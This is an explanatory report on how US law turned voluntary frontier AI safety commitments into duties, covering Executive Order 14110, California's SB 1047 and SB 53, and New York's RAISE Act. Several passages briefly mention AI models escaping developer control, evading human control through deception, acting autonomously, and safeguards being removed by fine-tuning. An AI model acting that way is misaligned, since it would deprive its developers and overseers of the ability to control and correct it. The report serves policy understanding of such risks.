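# How US law turned voluntary frontier AI safeguards into duties, from Executive Order 14110 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

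## What had AI developers promised voluntarily, and what are the ways of making a promise law?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies, many based in California, build them. Several of those companies, and many outside researchers, think such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a major cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. In mid-2023 no US statute specifically addressed those dangers, and the companies had only made public promises, which they could withdraw.

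From October 2023 on, the federal government, California and New York each tried to make some of these promises binding. The attempts include a presidential order, a California bill that the governor vetoed, a narrower one that he signed, and a New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties that survived are mostly duties to disclose, while most duties to meet a safety standard were dropped. Explaining that result requires knowing what the companies had promised and the different ways a promise can be made law.

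### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed at the White House to eight voluntary commitments, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

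Five of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) are relevant to catastrophic risk. The companies promised red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find out what harm it could do. They promised to protect model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who find flaws, and publish reports on new models. The other three commitments have little to do with catastrophe. They cover labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on bias and privacy, and AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

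Voluntary commitments that mentioned particular models originally covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording exempted a new model that only equalled the best one on the market. In September 2023, the White House changed the benchmark to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment.

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit. The companies reaffirmed the White House practices, and each made a new promise to publish a safety framework, its own plan for assessing and limiting severe risks, before the next AI summit, in France. The signatories included most of the White House group, along with xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More organisations had joined by 7 February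 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in the policy archive AGORA, sets out what such a framework should contain. The company names a threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explains how it chose that threshold, and gives examples of situations that would cross it. It tests how close its models come to the threshold and describes the measures that will keep the risk below it. If no measures can do that, it does not develop or deploy the model. For example, a hypothetical developer might set its threshold at "gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen" and test each new model against it. The developer would add filters and access controls if a model came close, and shelve the model if the filters failed.

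Everything in that chain depends on the developer. It picks the threshold (with input from governments "as appropriate"), runs the tests and judges the results. It may also revise its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Even so, legislators could draw on the published frameworks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), an expert study commissioned by California's governor, cited industry frameworks with explicit risk thresholds as a possible route to agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them.

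Seven practices from these documents recur in the later laws and bills.

| Practice | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Red-teaming of major new models for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for self-replication | Risk assessment before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Protecting model weights | Access only for staff who need it, secure storage, detection of insider threats | Cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards, with "robust security controls" for unreleased weights |
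| Publishing a safety framework | No commitment | A framework on severe risks, due by the French summit |
| Publishing model reports | A report with each significant new model on safety tests, limitations and suitable uses | Public reports on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts in red-teaming; rewards for outsiders who find flaws | Attention to outside results "as appropriate"; an explanation of how outsiders take part, "if at all" |
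| Sharing risk information with government | A promise to "work toward" sharing among companies and governments | More detail for home governments than for the public, "as appropriate" |
| Stopping when risk cannot be contained | No commitment | No development or deployment if the risk would stay above the company's own threshold |

### What a broken promise cost

No regulator could enforce these commitments as such. WilmerHale observed at the time that the White House version was broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism, and nobody had the job of checking whether the companies complied.

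The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can, however, act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers, because that is deception. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, argued on this ground that the FTC could enforce the White House pledges and probably would. It pointed to cases against firms that had falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. In summer 2026 the FTC opened an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both made the pledges, and of other companies. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Its subpoenas sought documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's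 *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Neither outlet tied the inquiry to the 2023 commitments.

Deception law is a weak substitute for a safety rule because it covers only mismatches between what a company said and what it did. It gives regulators little to enforce against a company that promised to "work toward" something, and nothing to enforce against a company that made no promise.

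To assess how well the companies kept their promises, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

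A zero in these figures means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. The study therefore cannot show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected, but it does show that outsiders still could not tell after two years of public promises. It therefore recommends precise commitments, fitted to each company's role, that the public can verify.

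### Four kinds of legal duty

The companies intended the voluntary commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the Biden White House described them as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. Two years later, the office of Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, said in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

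"Codifies" covers a lot of ground. A legislature that wants to turn a safety promise into law can impose at least four different duties:

- A duty to report to government. Under SB 53 a developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days.
- A duty to publish. Under the same law a developer that releases a new frontier model must post a report on its intended uses and restrictions, as described in WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)*.
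- A duty to follow one's own published plan. Under New York's RAISE Act the largest developers must maintain a published safety framework that they have actually implemented, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.
- A duty to meet a safety standard set by law. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have made developers of the most powerful models keep the ability to shut them down promptly, as Moses (2026) recounts in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*.

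Duties to report and to publish are both transparency duties, because they require the developer to disclose information. A duty to follow the developer's own plan is a self-binding duty, and a duty to meet a standard set by law is a safeguard duty.

Suppose a developer finishes a model, and its tests suggest that the model would give a biology student real help in making a dangerous virus. Under a duty to report, the developer must tell the state, perhaps in confidence, and may then release the model. Under a duty to publish, it must make the result public, but may still release the model. Under a self-binding duty, the developer must follow its own framework, so release is illegal if the framework rules it out at that level of risk, but legal if the framework only commits the developer to "consider further mitigations". Under a safeguard duty, a court or an agency decides whether the release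 met the legal standard, and it can rule against a developer that fully followed its own framework.

The self-binding duty is the hardest of these to judge in the abstract, because the company that must obey the rule also writes it. A strict framework now carries legal risk that a vague one does not, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer the vague one. Publicity may discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, since SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days, where rivals, journalists and legislators can see it. Which pressure is stronger will depend on how companies behave once the law is in force.

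A third-party audit, in which an outside body checks a developer's compliance, is not a fifth category because it is only as demanding as the duty it checks. An auditor who checks a company against its own weak plan can truthfully report full compliance.

### The 10^26 line

A law on frontier models must also define which models it covers. Most of the US measures set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Executive Order 14110 used this figure in 2023, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, also uses it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25.

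An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, largely the weights already mentioned. Tokens are the fragments of text, often a little shorter than a word, on which it trains. The six comes from the work that each parameter does for each token: about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four when the training procedure works out how to correct it. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens:

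6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

That model is just over the US threshold. Halving its training text would cut the total to about 5 × 10^25, which is below the US threshold but still well above the European one. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and only those count toward the total, so a 400-billion-parameter model that activates a tenth of its parameters would come to about 10^25 on the full text. Under SB 53 the developer must also add the computing it spends on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts at 9.5 × 10^25 can cross the threshold after its initial training.

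The number measures the size of the training effort. Bommasani and colleagues describe the practical advantages of using it. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply to it. Fairly authoritative methods exist for the calculation. Data centre operators may be able to check the number from outside, which matters because a rule can fail when each company alone decides whether it is covered.

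Training compute is a poor proxy for danger. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so models below a fixed threshold can come to have the capabilities it was meant to catch. Developers have also shifted effort from training to having models use more compute on each answer, which the training total doesn't include. A small model trained on the output of a large one can gain much of its skill with a fraction of the compute. Nor does the training total reflect how many people use a model or what they use it for. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a compute threshold should not be used alone and works best as an inexpensive first filter for deciding who deserves a closer look.

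SB 53 and the RAISE Act add a second filter based on revenue. Their heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that generic tests of company size could miss small firms with very capable models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

### The measures by date

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110. President Trump revokes it on 20 January 2025.
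- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect, as amended, on 1 January 2027.
- 23 July 2026: two members of the House of Representatives introduce the FRONTIER Act, which has not become law.
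- 18 September 2026: Newsom signs Executive Order N-9-26. The Governor of California's office publishes next steps on 18 November, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- 2028: audits begin under Illinois's SB 315, a start date given by Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

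## What did Executive Order 14110 make developers report, and why did the duty end after fifteen months?

President Biden made the first attempt to turn these promises into duties, acting without Congress. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, covered AI in workplaces, health care, government offices and many other areas. Section 4.2 contained its requirements for developers of the largest models.

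An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, so Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 did not bind any company directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies. A company had to report only after the Commerce Department sent it a demand, using a power that Congress had granted decades earlier.

### Who had to report, and what

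The order applied to what it called a "dual-use foundation model". The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. Such a model generally uses self-supervision, meaning it trains by predicting parts of its own data and needs no human labels. It also performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

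Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could explain how to culture a pathogen still counted, even if a filter made it refuse. This makes sense because users find ways around filters, and anyone who steals the weights can remove them.

The definition depends on what a model can do, which its developer learns only by training and testing it. Biden wanted reports to start earlier, while a company was still planning a model, so Section 4.2 covered "potential" dual-use models and left Commerce to define them by technical conditions. Until Commerce did so, the threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order does not explain why the biological threshold was a thousand times lower, but a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size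 than a chatbot.

A company above the threshold, or one that intended to cross it, had to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protection of the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

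The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until that guidance was ready, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not expressly require developers to run such tests, so a developer that had run none apparently had no results to report.

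Section 4.2 of the order required developers to tell the government about their red-teaming and how they protected model weights. The practices themselves, which companies had promised in July 2023, stayed voluntary.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. The interim threshold was a set of machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, though real training runs are slower because no cluster sustains its theoretical peak. The cluster reports complemented the developers' reports because a government that knew where the large clusters were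 could ask who was training on them, and might notice a developer that had not reported.

Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those rules were based on the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, but the duties on US developers needed a different legal basis.

### What the Defense Production Act allowed

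Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known powers let a president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders and pay for new production capacity. The Act also lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect premises as needed to administer it, expressly including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. Commerce relied on this power in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register.

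The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that also runs export controls, holds this power by delegation. It regularly surveys industries about their employment, supply chains and finances. These surveys are compulsory, and a company that fails to report risks civil and criminal consequences, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

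The information clause lets the government ask developers questions, but not decide how safe a model must be or forbid its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the reports would be vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but its rule contained no such standard, and NIST's guidelines were advisory. Section 4.2 therefore only required developers to report, and a developer could disclose an alarming test result and release the model anyway. Biden would have needed a different statute to forbid the release, and Congress had not passed one for AI.

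Even this limited use of the Act drew a legal objection. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, called the reporting rule an abuse of a Korean War-era authority. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, made the case against it at length. She reads the Act as a law about the supply of tangible things, and AI was not in short supply. Truman and Eisenhower used the Act for strategic minerals and defence contracts, Ford for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump for ventilators during the pandemic.

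Mehra concedes that the information clause is broad and that Biden "plausibly" drew his authority from it. But she argues that the clause exists to support the rest of the Act, so the president may request only the information he needs to secure goods and services for defence. She thinks the reports would mostly have helped officials design future regulation. She adds that courts might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance.

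Commerce had already given its answer in the proposed rule. Makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software build AI into their products and will want to use more powerful models. The government therefore needs to know how many US companies can supply such models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses where an error can kill, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needs to know what dangerous capabilities developers have found, so it can decide whether to invest in countering them.

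Commerce has the stronger argument on the wording of the Act, because the clause on industry studies does not require a shortage or an emergency. Mehra also takes several of the aims she criticises, such as labelling AI-made content and reducing discrimination, from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles. Section 4.2 has a narrower purpose, the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, "including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure". Mehra accepts that a president could probably impose a narrower version of the same duty, making AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if he tied the demand to a specific threat and a concrete defence need.

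Her objection is stronger against the red-team results. A defence survey would ordinarily ask how a supplier protects its product from sabotage, but whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a virus is a question about public safety. Commerce could connect that question to the industrial base only through possible future investments. A permanent quarterly duty for every model above a certain size, whether or not any defence contractor would ever use it, was also very different from an occasional survey. The order ended before any court had to rule on the objection.

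### The survey and the unfinished rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The bureau needed a regulation to turn this one-off demand into a standing duty, and it released a proposal on 9 September 2024.

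Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have reported by email. A developer that decided in March to start a training run above 10^26 operations in August would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up question. This process would have repeated every quarter. After its last large run or cluster purchase, the developer would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report.

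The bureau kept the order's three subjects and added a fourth, covering any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It raised the minimum network speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It planned a separate survey for biological models. The duties would cover US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign company that trained its models abroad would not have to report.

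The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule served as an early warning system for the next generation. The bureau put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among fifteen companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is little for companies spending heavily on computing power. This was the bureau's own estimate, however, and compliance might have taken longer.

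Business groups nevertheless objected to quarterly reporting. CCIA (2024), the technology trade association, supported the aim but asked for reports once or twice a year. It also wanted a list of exempt activities and complained that the definition of "training" was unclear. That complaint was fair, since the proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. SIIA (2024), which represents software companies, accepted the bureau's role under the Defense Production Act but raised concerns about quarterly reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, asked for annual reports in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). On that schedule, a developer could plan, train and release a model between two reports. These groups' requests would have kept the duty to report, but Americans for Prosperity Foundation wanted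 Commerce to withdraw the rule altogether.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wanted the reporting threshold to depend on a model's performance instead of its training compute. It pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute at NIST, already recommended assessing risk by capability. A performance threshold would measure danger more directly, but the duty to report would start later, after the model exists.

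Safety organisations wanted the rule to go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) proposed wider reporting on red-teaming, a registry of large collections of AI chips, and a confidential channel through which workers could contact the government. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* likewise recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. Both channels address a weakness in the proposal, under which the bureau would have learned about a model mainly from the company building it and had few ways to find out what that company had left out.

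The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the next presidential inauguration, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. AGORA's November 2024 entry lists the rule as not finalised, and Commerce appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it since.

### Did any developer file a report?

At least one company almost certainly answered the January 2024 survey. In the proposed rule, the bureau says it "collected information" through the survey and explains how the new duties would apply to companies that had already submitted complete answers.

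The bureau did not name any respondents, say how many companies replied or summarise what they told it, so the official record contains no evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or any other particular developer filed a report. This follows from the Defense Production Act, which forbids the government from publishing what companies disclose unless the president determines that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. CCIA welcomed that protection.

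The reports were secret because developers will describe their defences against hackers more candidly to officials who must keep them confidential than to the public, and because publishing red-team results on pathogens could itself be dangerous. But secrecy also meant that nobody outside the government could tell whether the duty was working. Researchers learned no more about how a company protected its weights than they had under the voluntary commitments. Nothing in the public record shows that the reports changed a decision by a company or an official, which made the duty hard to defend when a new president wanted to end it.

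### What the revocation ended

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, on subjects from climate policy to the Presidential Commission on the Supreme Court, and gave no specific reason for ending the AI reports. It also instructed two White House policy directors to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

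Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which stated his policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5, printed in the Federal Register (2025), ordered three senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

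A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but doing so does not by itself cancel a statute, a regulation or a contract. Revoking Executive Order 14110 therefore affected the parts of the reporting system differently.

| Part of the system | What it rested on | Effect of the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to require reports, with the interim thresholds | Executive Order 14110 | Ended at once |
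| Survey of January 2024 | The Defense Production Act and existing survey regulations | Left to Commerce and the review |
| Proposed quarterly rule | A draft under the same Act | Never took effect; left to Commerce and the review |
| Power to demand information from industry | The Defense Production Act | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality of answers already given | The Defense Production Act | Unchanged |
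| Testing agreements with NIST's AI Safety Institute | The companies' consent | Continued |

Commerce was no longer instructed to collect reports from AI developers, but it still had the legal power to send them another survey. It had no reason to, because the White House regarded Biden's AI policies as barriers to innovation.

The revocation released the companies from little, because the quarterly reporting duty had never come into force. The only demand known to have bound them was the survey, issued less than a year before the revocation. The fifteen months, counted from October 2023, are how long the order's instruction to Commerce was in force.

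Revoking the order did not cancel the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, because these depended on the companies' consent and not on section 4.2. In August 2024 each company had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the Biden administration's AI programme, access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and voluntary testing continued. The government thus kept some access to new models, but only when the developer agreed.

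### How long a rule made by order can last

Biden could set up the reporting programme quickly, and Trump could end it just as fast, because neither needed a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department had sent companies a survey 88 days after the order, faster than almost any legislature could have acted, and Trump ended the programme in one line.

A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency that wants to repeal one must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. But a regulation also needs officials who are willing to enforce it. Commerce had issued another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule on exports of advanced AI technology, on 15 January 2025, with compliance due to start that May. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new leadership announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials not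 to apply it, before publishing the regulation that would formally end it. If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in time, the new administration would probably have dropped it too, since Executive Order 14179 called for exemptions wherever an immediate repeal was impossible.

The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which Congress has to renew from time to time. Mehra notes that Congress let the Act lapse in 1990, shortly before the Gulf War.

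The Center for AI Policy, an AI safety advocacy group, backed the reporting rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. An explicit statute would have answered the objection about relying on a wartime supply law, and a new president could not have revoked it alone. A president could still have failed to enforce it, but restoring the duty would then have required only a change of officials. Congress passed no such statute. Days before Commerce released its proposal, California's legislature had passed a bill that went well beyond reporting.

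## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue a developer for releasing a model that was too dangerous, even if the developer had disclosed everything it knew about the danger. Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature amended it ten times. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to Tech Policy Press, and the Senate followed the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later.

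In *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener described SB 1047 as a measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". His office later said that SB 53 also put existing promises into law. The description fits several parts of SB 1047, such as the written safety plan. But the companies had promised in Seoul to stop when a risk exceeded a threshold they chose themselves, while under SB 1047 a court could have decided that the risk was too high.

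### Covered models and critical harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer would have had to estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

The cost test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. At 10^18 operations per dollar, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. If prices halved, the same run would cost $50 million, and a developer could have doubled its size before the bill applied. The state's Government Operations Agency could have updated the number of operations from 2027, but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

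A company would also have become a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The result would have been a new covered model, and the company would have taken on the full set of duties. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting someone else's model would have had none of these duties.

The original developer would also have had duties for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Read literally, the definition excluded copies that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although removing a model's safeguards can cost far less. This looks like a drafting error, because the bill elsewhere required developers to plan for that kind of modification.

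The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
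- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It counted a harm only if a model had caused or "materially enabled" it. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that in practice judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exception would cover a model that repeated a well-known web page. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it would not cover a model that combined obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon.

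### Before training

Before training a model, a developer would first have needed reasonable cybersecurity to prevent its theft, misuse or unsafe modification, including by skilled, well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. This would have turned the voluntary promise companies made to the White House to protect model weights into a legal duty.

The bill would also have required the developer to be able to shut the model down promptly and fully, which meant stopping its training and every copy under the developer's control. Before a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure, since a hospital or a power company might depend on the model. The shutdown requirement would not have covered copies on other people's machines, so a developer could still have published its weights for anyone to download.

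The third requirement was a written safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. Anthropic (2024), in a letter to the Assembly on 23 July, called these protocols "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. SB 1047 specified what the protocol had to contain:

- protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care if they worked;
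- a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- an account of how the tests dealt with later modifications, such as someone removing the safeguards, and with the model's possible use in creating another dangerous model;
- the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown;
- the procedure for changing the protocol.

The developer would have had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, follow it as written, and publish it and any material change within 30 days. It could have redacted trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger the public, but the attorney general could have demanded the full text.

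SB 1047 would have legally required developers to follow the safety protocols they wrote for themselves. To discourage vague plans, it would also have required each protocol to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. A promise to "consider further mitigations" would probably not have been specific enough.

### Before use or release

A developer would have had to meet the next duties before using the model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The duties would therefore have covered internal uses, such as having an unreleased model write the company's software, as well as public release.

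The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have had to take reasonable care to install suitable safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable, so that investigators could link a harmful act to the model.

The bill's clearest safeguard duty would have barred a developer from using or releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

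The ban did not mention reasonable care or what the developer knew. On a strict reading, a developer could have tested carefully, missed a danger and still broken the law by releasing the model. A court might well have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known at the time, but the text did not specify this.

No official had to approve a release. The developer made the first judgment, and the attorney general could challenge it in court.

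### After release

SB 1047 would have required the developer to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first using or releasing the model. The statement had to describe the critical harms the model might cause and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The developer also had to review its protocol and safeguards annually, and to submit a new statement every year while the model remained in use.

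From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance with all of these duties. Auditors would therefore have had to consider whether the developer had taken reasonable care, as well as whether it had followed its own protocol. The bill would have required the developer to publish the report with redactions, but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The state's binding rules for audits were not due until 1 January 2027, so the first auditors might have had to work without them.

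A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The clock started when it learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. A reportable incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm in one of four ways:

- the model acted on its own, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, leaked or gained unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
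- important technical or administrative controls failed;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

### What "reasonable care" means

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A driver who misses a visible pedestrian because he is reading a text message has not met it. A defendant can meet the standard even if an accident happens. Courts generally consider how likely and how serious the harm was, and how hard it would have been to prevent.

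The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under California law. It was much less clear what that duty required, especially when a criminal or terrorist directly caused the harm. To explain the problem, Anthropic said that a court would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the maker had no realistic way to stop him, whereas an AI developer can, in principle, train its model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse of their models and take reasonable measures against it.

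SB 1047 gave courts four factors for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

The bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could not have won simply by showing that it had followed its own protocol, because the protocol might have been poor. Matching its competitors would not have been a complete defense either, because a whole industry can be careless. Competitors' practice would still have mattered, though. Only a few companies build models of this size, so if one had adopted a better test, the attorney general could have cited it against the others.

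Suppose four companies have comparably powerful models. Three of them fine-tune a copy of each new model to remove its refusals, then measure how much the copy helps biology students plan the production of a dangerous virus. The fourth releases its finished model after checking only that it refuses requests for such help.

If the fourth company promised the fine-tuning test in its protocol, it failed to follow that protocol, and the attorney general doesn't need to mention competitors. If the protocol omitted the test, she could argue that it was inferior to the other three and that the company's investigation was less rigorous. She could add that SB 1047 expressly required protocols to deal with modified models.

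The company could still defend itself. It might show that it had removed virology papers from the training data, and use its records to prove that the model knew too little to help anyone, even if it refused no requests. A court could accept that a reasonable developer would have skipped the test in those circumstances. The court would probably be less persuaded if the company had skipped the test to release the model three weeks earlier.

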